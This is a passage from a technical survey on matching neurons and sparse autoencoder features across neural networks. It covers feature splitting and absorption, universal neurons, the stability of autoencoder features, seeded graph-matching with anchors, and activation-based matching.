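In the simplest case, a unit has exactly one counterpart. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. One SAE had a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", and the other had a feature with nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.97) and automatic description.

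Other units have no counterpart. The first SAE also had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The best one-to-one pairing matched it to a feature for short strings of characters inside longer words, with a similarity of only 0.10.

A unit can also have several partial counterparts. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, found two features for the word "United" in one SAE. If another network has a single feature for that word, neither of the two fully matches it.

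Two networks can share a subspace without sharing any axes in it. Suppose each network uses two units to represent where an object is in an image. One has a unit for horizontal position and a unit for vertical position, while the other has a unit for position along each diagonal. Each pair of numbers determines the other, so the networks hold the same information. But each diagonal unit resembles both units of the first network equally, so there is no correct pairing.

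### Splitting and absorption

Partial counterparts commonly arise through splitting, where several narrow features replace a broad one, and absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised model of each. They compare SAEs by optimal transport, which gives each feature a mass proportional to its average squared activation, or energy. It then moves the mass of one SAE onto the other so that, on average, mass moves between features with activations as similar as possible. Unlike a one-to-one pairing, this can divide a feature's mass among several partners.

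In the splitting model, a feature in the first SAE has activation $z$. In the second SAE, several features with the same direction divide the inputs among themselves. Each has activation $z$ on its own part of the inputs and zero elsewhere. If part $i$ carries energy $m_i$ out of a total of $m$, the similarity between the activations of the original feature and those of part $i$ is

$$\sqrt{m_i/m}.$$

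If two parts carry 64% and 36% of the energy, their similarities to the original feature are 0.8 and 0.6. A one-to-one matching pairs the original with the larger part and leaves the smaller part unmatched. With four equal parts, every similarity is 0.5. A researcher who requires at least 0.7 would conclude that the feature has no counterpart, although the four parts together reproduce it exactly. Comparing directions would instead suggest that it has one, because all four parts have the same direction as the original.

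For absorption, suppose the first SAE has a feature for words that start with L and one for the word "lion", and both are active on "lion". In the second SAE, the L feature is off for "lion", and the "lion" feature also contributes what the L feature would have. Let $\varphi$ be the share of the L feature's energy in the first SAE that comes from "lion". If the first SAE's two features have proportional activations on "lion", the similarities are as follows.

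| First SAE | L feature without "lion" | "lion" feature that includes L |
|---|---|---|
| L feature | $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ | $\sqrt{\varphi}$ |
| "lion" feature | 0 | 1 |

Optimal transport sends a share $\varphi$ of the L feature's mass to the new "lion" feature and the rest to the reduced L feature. At $\varphi = 0.2$, the two L features have a similarity of 0.89, so a one-to-one matching pairs both features correctly. If many words absorb the L feature and it loses 60% of its energy, the similarity falls to 0.63. The old and new "lion" features have identical activations, but the new one's direction includes part of the L direction. If the "lion" and L contributions are equally strong, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.71.

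In a real SAE, all the features compete for partners, so the division is less tidy. In two SAEs trained on a very small language model, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of features that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first feature's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's mass.

Splitting should also weaken the evidence percolation relies on. If a feature shares 16 neighbours with its counterpart and the counterpart splits in half, each half may keep only about eight of them.

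### Few neurons recur between training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five training runs of GPT-2 with the same architecture and data to see how many neurons have counterparts. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, some correlations are high by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations within each layer, roughly as a rotation would, and used the result as a baseline. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation in each of the other models, averaged over the four, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

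In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) and higher in GPT-2 Small (4.16%). Universal neurons tend to have large weights and activate rarely but strongly, and most have a clear interpretation. For example, one is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the low numbers don't come from one unusual training run. On average, a neuron's correlation with its best match differed by only 0.05 between the most and least similar of the other four models. So a neuron with no close match in one run usually has none in the others.

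Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five runs of GPT-2 Small through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The final share was 11.33% with a looser threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a stricter one of 0.6, so even the loosest threshold leaves almost nine in ten neurons without a clear counterpart. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off the others, which suggests that the few neurons that can be matched are unusually important.

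One likely reason for the low overlap is superposition. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features, and each training run can group them differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of one network that assigns features 1 and 2 to one neuron and 3 and 4 to the next, while another groups 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. A neuron in one network then shares at most one feature with any neuron in the other. If the features are independent and equally strong, the highest correlation between two such neurons is 0.5, even though both networks have learned the same features.

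Longon and colleagues tested this with small networks that had to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two training runs of the same network arranged their common features differently, and almost no neuron had a match above 0.5. With 16 or 32 neurons, comparing SAE features instead of neurons made the two runs match much better. With 8 neurons it made the match worse, probably because the runs had few features in common.

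They then compared pairs of image classifiers. SAE features matched better than neurons in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but worse in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) found that, across a range of pretrained networks, one network's SAE features usually predicted another network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did.

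### SAE features reappear more often, within one model

SAE features are therefore better candidates for matching, but most measurements of their overlap compare SAEs trained on the same model. That is an easier problem than matching features across two networks, because the activations are identical and only the SAE's initialization changes.

Even when two SAEs are trained on the same model, many features of one don't appear in the other. Paulo and Belrose match features twice, once by the weights that detect them and once by the directions they write. They count a feature as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in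 none of the other eight.

Smaller SAEs agree more across training runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared training runs for SAEs of three sizes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with only 15 features to classify reasoning steps and retrained it five times. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated training the most, with 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. The table gives the share of one SAE's features that had a match in another. The matching criteria differ somewhat, so small differences between sources mean little.

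| Source | Features in each SAE | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | 16,384 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | 42% |
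| Paulo and Belrose | about 131,000 | 30% |

The 75% for GPT-2 is an average over features that differ widely in how often they reappear. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. More training shrank this second group, but its share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in another SAE, but the subspace that best summarised them in one SAE also described those of another well. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data. They made 80 features with independent directions in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 more in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs recovered the same plane but with different axes, like the horizontal and diagonal units in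 the example about position. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

Overlap also depends on the SAE's training method. In the GPT-2 tests, an older type of SAE, which penalises large activations instead of fixing how many features can be active, had fewer than 1% unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion from under 2% to about 35%. But most features stopped working during training, and in one setting only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so a high overlap can simply mean that the SAE has kept fewer features.

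### Features in different models

Two separately trained models also differ in their activations, so their features should overlap less. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired the SAE features of different models by the correlation of their activations. They dropped pairs that mainly responded to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, with a range of 10 to 30%, but for two versions of Llama 3, 7% remained.

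These percentages are rough estimates of overlap. The punctuation filter may discard real counterparts, and a shared keyword is weak evidence that two features play the same role. The estimates also come from only 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, too few to assess rare features well.

The remaining features had similar overall geometry. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, Lan and colleagues measured how well linear combinations of the paired directions in one model line up with those in the other. The score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. But the distances between features in one model had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the distances between their counterparts in the other. That is well above chance, but it is a poor sign for percolation on a graph that joins features with similar directions, because two features that are close together in one model will often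 not be close in the other.

Overlap doesn't require identical architectures. *Towards Universality* (2024) found many similar features in transformers and in Mamba models, which process text without attention. Researchers can also create an overlap by training one SAE for several models at once. Ognev and colleagues did this for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of the best-matched features from separate SAEs. For the same piece of text, all four models had about 59 of their 128 strongest features in common.

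*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes a similar approach, translating the activations of four models into a common space and training a single SAE there. The SAE also worked on a fifth model, OLMo, without retraining. These results show that different models have enough common structure to support one set of features. Separately trained SAEs might not each find that set, however, because joint training favors features that the models share.

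McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine training runs of Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations worse than a constant would have. With a single rotation fitted to one batch of activations, the autoencoder did nearly as well as on its own run. If this result holds up, separate runs of a model have largely the same features in differently rotated residual streams.

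But good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature keeps its meaning. McCann also reports that, before any rotation, the highest cosine similarity between an SAE feature's direction and those from another run averaged above 0.9. That is hard to explain if the axes are unrelated, unless something else, such as a common starting point for the SAEs, made the directions similar.

### How missing counterparts affect percolation

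A rough calculation shows how much overlap percolation needs. Take two networks with $n = 10{,}000$ units each, in which only a share $t$ of the units have a counterpart. As in the earlier example, let $p = 20/n$, $s = 0.9$ and $r = 2$, and suppose that units without counterparts have just as many connections as the rest. Only the $tn$ true pairs can help one another grow, so $tn$ replaces $n$ in the formula for the critical anchor number:

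$$m_c = \frac{1}{2\,tn\,(ps^2)^2} \approx \frac{19}{t}.$$

The formula assumes that marks are still rare at the bottleneck. This assumption becomes less accurate as the overlap shrinks, so the last column of the table does not use it.

| Overlap $t$ | Units with a counterpart | Common neighbours per true pair | $m_c$ from the formula | $m_c$ without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16.2 | 19 | 20 |
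| 0.75 | 7,500 | 12.2 | 25 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 4.9 | 64 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 3.2 | 95 | 144 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.8 | no spread | no spread |

An overlap of 0.75, as for the SAEs of GPT-2, makes little difference. At an overlap of 0.3, the matching needs three to four times as many anchors as with full overlap, but it still reaches about 94% of the units that have counterparts. At 0.2, the typical figure from Lan and colleagues, it needs about 144 anchors and reaches only about two thirds of those units.

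If 5% of units have a counterpart, roughly the share of universal neurons in GPT-2 Small, true partners have fewer than one common neighbour on average, so the matching can't spread whatever anchors it starts from. With 100 of the 500 true pairs as anchors, the algorithm would find about five more and stop. Even with 499 as anchors, the last pair would have only about a 20% chance of receiving two marks.

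Units without counterparts also cause errors, as they probably did on the e-mail graphs. At $t = 0.75$, each network has 2,500 such units. Once the algorithm has matched the 7,500 true pairs, about 1,800 pairs of leftover units have two marks by chance. Many of these pairs share units, so the algorithm couldn't match them all, but it would match about 1,000.

Raising the threshold at the end of the run removes most of these errors. True pairs have 12 marks on average by then, so requiring at least four excludes nearly all the leftovers and loses about 0.2% of true pairs. At $t = 0.3$, true pairs have fewer marks, so a final threshold of three still excludes nearly all the leftovers but leaves about a sixth of true pairs unmatched.

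Comparing full weights instead of counting marks doesn't solve the problem for neurons. In the earlier example with 3,072 units, a 5% overlap leaves about 154 true pairs. At a weight correlation of 0.36, matching a typical unit directly takes about 120 anchors, so a researcher would have to verify most of the pairs to find the rest. At 0.13, it takes about 950 anchors, six times the number of true pairs.

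### Matching only stable units, or whole subspaces

One way around this is to leave out units that are unlikely to have counterparts. For SAE features, that means keeping only the stable ones, which recur across SAEs of the same model. For neurons, the signs that Gurnee and colleagues describe, such as large weights and rare but strong activity, could help pick out candidates in each network separately.

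Leaving out units that have no counterpart mainly prevents false matches. It doesn't reduce the number of anchors needed, because those units never supplied useful marks. A strict selection can even raise that number, because it also removes some units that do have counterparts. For example, the formula gives 25 anchors for the full set of 10,000 features at $t = 0.75$, but 37 if one keeps only 5,200 stable features and all of them have counterparts.

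The features left unmatched seem to matter less on average. In the 96 SAEs, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also responded more often to fragments of words than to meanings. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed.

However, some of them are specific and easy to interpret, like the feature for country names in Supreme Court citations. A researcher looking for one rare behaviour may need such a feature. A feature that is stable within one model may also be missing from another.

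The alternative is to match subspaces. Lan and colleagues grouped features by topic and compared the groups between models. For 24 features related to emotions in two Pythia models, the subspace similarity was 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. But for 21 features related to countries in two Gemma models, the similarity was 0.39, against 0.17 after shuffling, a difference that could be due to chance.

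A map between subspaces can translate activations even where the two networks use different axes, so it can recover information that one-to-one matching misses. But, like the rotation that Puri and colleagues used to transfer labels, it relates each unit to a mixture of units in the other network, so an edit to one unit can't be transferred to a single counterpart. Percolation could still treat each subspace as a node, but the graph would have far fewer nodes, and someone would first have to decide how to divide each network's activation space into subspaces.

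## What verifying an anchor shows, and what a wrong anchor costs

The earlier calculations of anchor counts assume that a researcher knows which anchors are right. To verify a pair, the researcher can check whether its two units point in the same direction, respond to the same inputs, or have the same effect on the output when removed. These tests can give different answers for the same pair.

### Direction, activation and effect

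Suppose a layer's activation vector has three coordinates, and the model's output is the sum of the first two, so the third has no effect. The table describes four features and their activations on four inputs.

| Feature | Direction | Activations | Change in output when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | −2, −2, 0, 0 |
| Q | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, −2, −2 |
| R | (0, 1, 0) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | −2, −2, 0, 0 |
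| S | (0, 0, 1) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If P comes from one SAE and Q, R and S come from another, P's counterpart depends on how we compare them. It is Q if we compare directions, although P and Q are never active on the same input. It could be R or S if we compare activations. It is R if we compare effects, even though P and R are perpendicular.

Suvorikova and colleagues, who proved that similarity of direction and of activation can vary independently, also worked out how both relate to the effect. They assume that removing a feature is a small change, and that the later layers respond to small changes in the same linear way on every input. If $J$ is the matrix that turns a small change at the layer into a change in the output, then

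$$\text{effect similarity} = \text{activation similarity} \times \cos(Jd_1, Jd_2),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two directions. The cosine is at most 1, so two features can't have more similar effects than activations. In this approximation, comparing activations can rule a pair out but can't confirm it. The original angle between the directions matters much less, because the later layers can turn perpendicular directions into the same change, as with P and R. Real models respond differently to different inputs, so there the limit applies to a weighted activation similarity, which gives more weight to inputs on which the features have more influence.

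### Removing a feature and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested effects directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three combinations of model, layer and SAE size, Li trained five SAEs on the same layer from different random starting weights. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each feature with its match in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per combination. The matches came from the one-to-one pairing that made the directions of paired features most similar overall.

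Li then removed a feature, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the final output. Removing the match instead gave a change $\delta'$. The output error compares the two over 500 images that Li hadn't used to train the SAEs:

$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match with exactly the right effect at half the strength would barely pass.

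| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 21% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 11% |

A match is strong if the directions of the two features have a cosine above 0.7 and so do the weights that detect them, much like Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared feature. Every pair that passed was a strong match, but many strong matches failed. The low pass rate at layer 6 of DINOv2 doesn't depend much on the cut-off, since only 16% of pairs would pass even with an allowed error of 0.5.

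The passes are very unlikely to be coincidences. When Li matched features to SAEs whose directions had stayed random during training, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every direction but swapped the weights that detect the features. Each feature then had a match with exactly the same direction, like P and Q, but none of these pairs passed.

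Why do so many strong matches fail? One can see much of the reason at the layer itself, before the later layers act. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two directions, $a$ the similarity of the activations, and $g$ the overall strength of the match's activations relative to the first feature's. The error between what the two features add to the layer is then

$$1 + g^2 - 2gca.$$

If the strengths are equal and both similarities are 0.9, the error is 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25. Both similarities have to be about 0.94 to bring it under that limit. With a direction cosine of 0.7, even identical activations leave an error of 0.6. So a cosine of 0.7 may be enough to call two features related, but it is far too low to treat them as interchangeable.

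This layer comparison wrongly predicted the result of the output test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the comparison took about 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers took 1.1 seconds. But one pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

When choosing anchors, avoiding wrong pairs matters more than finding every right one. Li used a simple rule that did well by that standard, accepting a pair if the directions had a cosine of at least 0.96 and the detecting weights a cosine of at least 0.71. At layer 6, the rule missed 53 of the 304 pairs that passed the output test, but only 4 of the 255 pairs it accepted failed the test. In the other two settings, 1 of 993 and 15 of 1,734 accepted pairs failed.

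Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures. Li also replaced each match with a weighted combination of features from the second SAE, fitted to reproduce what the first feature adds to the layer. At layer 6, this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345. It is still unclear whether the features that pass also keep their meaning. Li tried to name features by the labelled objects they respond to, but more than nine in ten got no name.

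### The same test between two models

Li's two SAEs share one model, so both changes pass through the same later layers and end up in the same coordinates. To compare effects across two separately trained models, one needs an output that both models share. Image classifiers with the same classes have one, and so do language models with the same vocabulary. For those language models, one can compare how removing a unit changes the score of each possible next token. If the vocabularies differ, one could restrict the comparison to tokens or answers that both models can produce.

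Even then, counterparts may differ in how much they matter. Suppose removing a unit from the first model lowers the score of the right word by 0.8, but removing its counterpart from the second lowers it by only 0.3, because other units there do part of the same job. The output error is $(0.5/0.8)^2 = 0.39$, so the pair fails, although both units push the prediction the same way. Between models, it may make more sense to compare the pattern of changes across many inputs and tokens and ignore their overall size. This test is weaker, so one would also have to run it on shuffled pairs to find out how often unrelated units pass.

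One can also substitute one unit for the other. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) did this between layers of a single language model in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They describe each feature by the tokens that activate it most, and compare features from different layers using the model's states at those tokens in one common layer. They then replace features with their matches and measure how well the model still predicts text.

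Prediction quality is not sensitive enough to check anchors. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, another language model judged 58.6% of the new method's matches to have similar descriptions, compared with 20.4% for an older method that compares directions. Yet the prediction loss was 2.74784 for the new method and 2.74774 for the old one. A good match and a poor one can leave the model almost equally accurate because a single feature contributes so little to most predictions. Li's test avoids this by dividing by the size of the feature's own effect.

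Substituting a unit from one model into another also requires a map that translates the unit's contribution into the second model's activation space. The bridges that Gao and colleagues trained between sparse and dense models do this. A successful edit through a bridge verifies the map but not a pair of units, because the map may spread the change over many units of the second model. To verify a pair, one would have to replace the proposed counterpart's contribution with the translated one, and check that this works better than replacing the contributions of other units.

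### How a wrong anchor spreads marks

The six-node example from the explanation of percolation shows how a wrong anchor can cause wrong matches. The anchors were a–A and b–B, and the algorithm correctly matched c, d and e. If the second anchor is b–E instead, c–C and c–F each have two marks after the algorithm has used both anchors, so it picks one at random.

- If it picks c–F, F's only neighbours are A and E, which already have partners. The matching stops with one new pair, which is wrong.
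- If it picks c–C, it goes on to match d–D correctly. But E is taken, so e can't get its true partner, and the algorithm matches e–B.

A wrong anchor gives marks to wrong pairs and prevents two nodes from being matched to their true partners.

In a large sparse graph, the misleading marks do much less damage. The earlier graph has 10,000 nodes, with 20 neighbours per node in the hidden graph and $s = 0.9$. Each node has about 18 neighbours in each observed graph, so any anchor marks roughly $18 \times 18 = 324$ pairs. About 16 of these are true pairs if the anchor is right, compared with an average of only 0.03 if it is wrong. But with 100 million possible pairs, marks from two different anchors rarely land on the same wrong pair. Kazemi and colleagues describe this as marks getting "diluted".

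With 30 right anchors and 100 random wrong ones, about 11 true pairs and 9 wrong pairs reach two marks immediately. When 130 pairs are in use, each further pair brings only about 0.14 new wrong pairs to the threshold, so errors soon stop spreading. The true pairs have already passed the bottleneck of 38 and keep multiplying. Wrong pairs would start to sustain their own growth only with about 950 pairs in use, and by then most of their nodes would usually have been matched correctly.

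Experiments by Yartseva and Grossglauser support this. They report that wrong anchors mostly affected when the matching began to spread widely and had only a minor effect on the error rate. They suggest a higher threshold $r$ as one remedy, though it requires more anchors.

### What partly wrong anchors require

If wrong anchors merely fail to help, their cost is easy to calculate. When a share $\beta$ of the anchors is right, percolation needs $m_c/\beta$ anchors in total. The cost is higher when one scores pairs by their full weights, because every wrong anchor adds noise to every score. The total number of anchors then has to exceed

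$$\frac{2\ln n}{\beta^2\rho^2}.$$

The table applies both formulas to earlier examples, assuming that the errors are random.

| Share of anchors that are right | Percolation, 10,000 nodes, $s = 0.9$ | Full weights, 3,072 units, $\rho = 0.36$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 120 |
| 90% | 21 | 150 |
| 80% | 24 | 190 |
| 59% | 32 | 360 |
| 50% | 38 | 500 |

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 59% of strong matches passed Li's test. A researcher who accepted all the strong matches as anchors would need almost three times as many anchors for the weighted score as one whose anchors were all correct. This estimate may be too high, since a pair that fails the output test could still have similar connections. For sparse percolation, checking a few more pairs loosely may take less work than checking each one thoroughly, but careful checking is much more worthwhile for dense networks.

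The proven guarantees cover a narrower range of cases. Kazemi and colleagues' guarantee for the NoisySeeds algorithm allows many random wrong anchors, but only in very sparse graphs. At $n = 10{,}000$, the graph must have fewer than five neighbours per node.

Density matters because, with one random wrong anchor for each node, about $(nps)^4/2$ wrong pairs get two marks from these anchors. For 20 neighbours and $s = 0.9$, that is 52,000 wrong pairs, whatever the size of the graph. This is a tolerable 5% of the number of true pairs in a graph with a million nodes, but five times the number of true pairs in a graph with 10,000. The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely large graphs, and a layer with a few thousand units is far from that limit.

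*Graph Matching with Partially-Correct Seeds* (Yu, Xu and Lin, 2021) starts with a complete pairing of the nodes, in which an unknown share $\beta$ of the pairs is correct. Its one-hop algorithm counts the marks each candidate pair gets from this whole pairing, then repeatedly matches the pair with the most marks. Because the algorithm has no fixed threshold, it also works in dense graphs.

On average, a wrong pair gets $n(ps)^2$ marks. A true pair gets an extra $\beta n\,ps^2(1-p)$ from the right anchors. The wrong pairs' counts vary by about $\sqrt n\,ps$, and the highest of $n$ such counts exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times that amount. The true pair should therefore win if the number of right pairs satisfies

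$$\beta n > \frac{\sqrt{2n\ln n}}{s(1-p)}.$$

For 10,000 nodes, $p = 0.1$ and $s = 0.9$, that is about 530 correct pairs, so the method could tolerate an error rate of almost 95%. Yu and colleagues prove the same growth rate, $\sqrt{n\log n}$, for dense graphs, and Araya and colleagues found it for weighted graphs. With the constants in the theorem, however, this example would require more than 10,000 correct pairs.

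For sparse graphs, Yu and colleagues give a two-hop algorithm that, like Mossel and Xu's method, counts anchors two steps away. If $p = n^{-3/4}$, their one-hop guarantee requires a number of correct anchors proportional to $n^{3/4}\log n$, while $\sqrt{n\log n}$ is enough for two hops. The advantage disappears in denser graphs, where even wrong pairs share many anchors two steps away.

### Anchors that the algorithm can overrule

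Basic percolation keeps every anchor in the final matching, whatever evidence appears later. ExpandWhenStuck also keeps its anchors, and Babayov's repair method revises the other matches but starts each run from the original anchors. In NoisySeeds, the anchors give out the first marks, but the matching starts empty, so an anchor must collect $r$ marks like any other pair to enter it. A wrong anchor therefore no longer blocks its two nodes. Once NoisySeeds matches a pair, though, that match is also permanent.

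Wrong anchors are easy to recognise after a successful run. In the graph with 10,000 nodes, a right anchor receives about 16 marks from the rest of the matching, while a random wrong one receives 0.03 on average. One can therefore remove any anchor with no marks and run the algorithm again. This check doesn't work before the run, or if the matching fails to spread, because the anchors can then only be compared with one another, and two right anchors are neighbours in both graphs with a probability of only 0.0016.

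Dense networks allow an earlier check, which leaves out one anchor at a time and scores it using the rest. With 50 anchors, each having weights to the other 49, the average scores of right and wrong anchors differ by about 2.5 standard deviations at $\rho = 0.36$, enough to flag most wrong ones. At $\rho = 0.13$, they differ by only 0.9, which is too little. Units in the same layer have no weights between them, so the check also needs anchors spread over neighbouring layers.

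Weight matching and the projected power method can change any anchor, since they use the initial pairing only as a starting point. This corrects errors when the rest of the pairing is good, but when most of the pairing is arbitrary, the methods can discard correct anchors because they give them no more weight than other pairs. A sensible compromise would be to keep verified anchors fixed for the first few rounds, then let the algorithm change them once it has matched many other units.

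### Errors that agree with one another

Most of these results assume that errors are random. Kazemi and colleagues assume that every wrong pair enters the anchor set independently, and Yu and colleagues choose the initial pairing at random without reference to the graphs. A researcher's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because a wrong pair that passes a careful check probably consists of two similar units, such as features for related words.

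Similar units may have many of the same neighbours, so a single mistake of this kind could even give some useful marks. A group of mistakes that are consistent with one another is more dangerous. In the ring example, the true pairing was a–w, b–y, c–x and d–z. If the anchors are a–y and b–x, the matching continues with c–z and d–w. All four pairs are wrong, but every edge agrees, so nothing in the graphs reveals the error. Something similar could happen if two networks each had several groups of features with the same internal structure, such as one group per language, and a researcher paired the French group in one with the Spanish group in the other. The wrong anchors would then be as consistent with one another as correct ones.

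*Impact of Clustering on the Performance of Network De-anonymization* (Chiasserini, Garetto and Leonardi, 2015) finds that tightly connected groups make matching algorithms more vulnerable to errors but can greatly reduce the number of anchors needed. If units form clusters, it would therefore help to include anchors from many clusters and to check that each cluster as a whole corresponds to one in the other network.

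Matching algorithms can sometimes correct errors that follow a pattern. Yu and colleagues matched three-dimensional shapes using an initial pairing produced by another algorithm, so its errors weren't random. Their two-hop algorithm corrected most of them and did better than both the one-hop version and NoisySeeds. But when an adversary can choose the errors, the known guarantees hold only if a vanishing share of the pairs is wrong.

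### The easiest pairs to verify

Right anchors are probably not a random sample of units. The easiest pairs to find and verify have strong, distinctive activations, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the few neurons that recur across training runs in the same way. Li found similar but inconsistent evidence for SAE features. At layer 6 of DINOv2, where few pairs passed, Li took the features that passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. In each of the five SAEs, these features reconstructed more of the layer's activity than any of 200 random sets of the same size. Four of the five SAEs for SigLIP gave the same result. At layer 11 of DINOv2, where most pairs passed, only one SAE gave this result, and in two others most of the random sets did better.

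This bias can help the matching start, because units with many strong connections reach more candidates. In some social networks, a single well-connected anchor was enough. But the bias also makes the rest of the problem look easier than it is. Suppose the weights between anchors have a correlation of 0.5 across the two networks, while those between typical counterparts have a correlation of 0.36. A researcher who measured only the anchors would conclude that 64 anchors are enough to match a typical unit directly, when it takes about 120.

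The same applies to measuring accuracy. If a researcher sets aside 20 of 100 verified pairs and the algorithm recovers 19 of them, the result suggests 95% accuracy on units that are easy to verify. It is weak evidence of accuracy on the other units, many of which may have no counterpart.

The remedy is to choose units at random before looking for their counterparts, and to record both successes and failures. Li did this within one model, so the pass rates of 12 to 70% apply to typical features of those SAEs. A researcher could start the matching with hand-picked pairs and test it on a separate random sample. At a pass rate of 12%, finding 30 verified pairs by random sampling would take about 250 attempts.

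## How seeded matching compares with rival methods

Finding and checking anchors takes a lot of work that is often unnecessary. If both networks can run on the same inputs, activation matching can compare every pair of units directly, without a graph or anchors. The extra work of a method that relies on anchors is therefore justified only if the method offers something that activation matching can't.

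### Activation matching

In *Convergent Learning*, Li and colleagues ran the whole ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs, through their image classifiers and recorded each unit's activations. For unit $i$ of one network and unit $j$ of another, with activations $x_i$ and $y_j$, they then calculated the correlation

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i-\mu_i)(y_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

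where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a unit's mean and standard deviation. Correlations don't depend on a unit's scale, and finding the best one-to-one pairing from them is a linear assignment problem.

Li and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which gives each unit its best partner even if another unit already has that partner. In the first layer, the best correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. For most units, one-to-one matching chose the same partner as the looser rule. Where it chose a different one, that partner was often much less correlated with the unit. For example, if one network used six filters for faces and the other only five, one-to-one matching could give the sixth filter an almost unrelated partner.

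They repeated the matching with mutual information to check whether correlation was missing more complicated relationships. Mutual information measures how much one unit's activation reveals about another's, whatever form the relationship takes. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Activation matching needs surprisingly few inputs. If two units are unrelated, their measured correlation over $N$ independent inputs is typically about $1/\sqrt N$, and the highest of $n$ such correlations is about $\sqrt{2\ln n/N}$. A true pair with correlation $c$ should therefore stand out if

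$$N > \frac{2\ln n}{c^2}.$$

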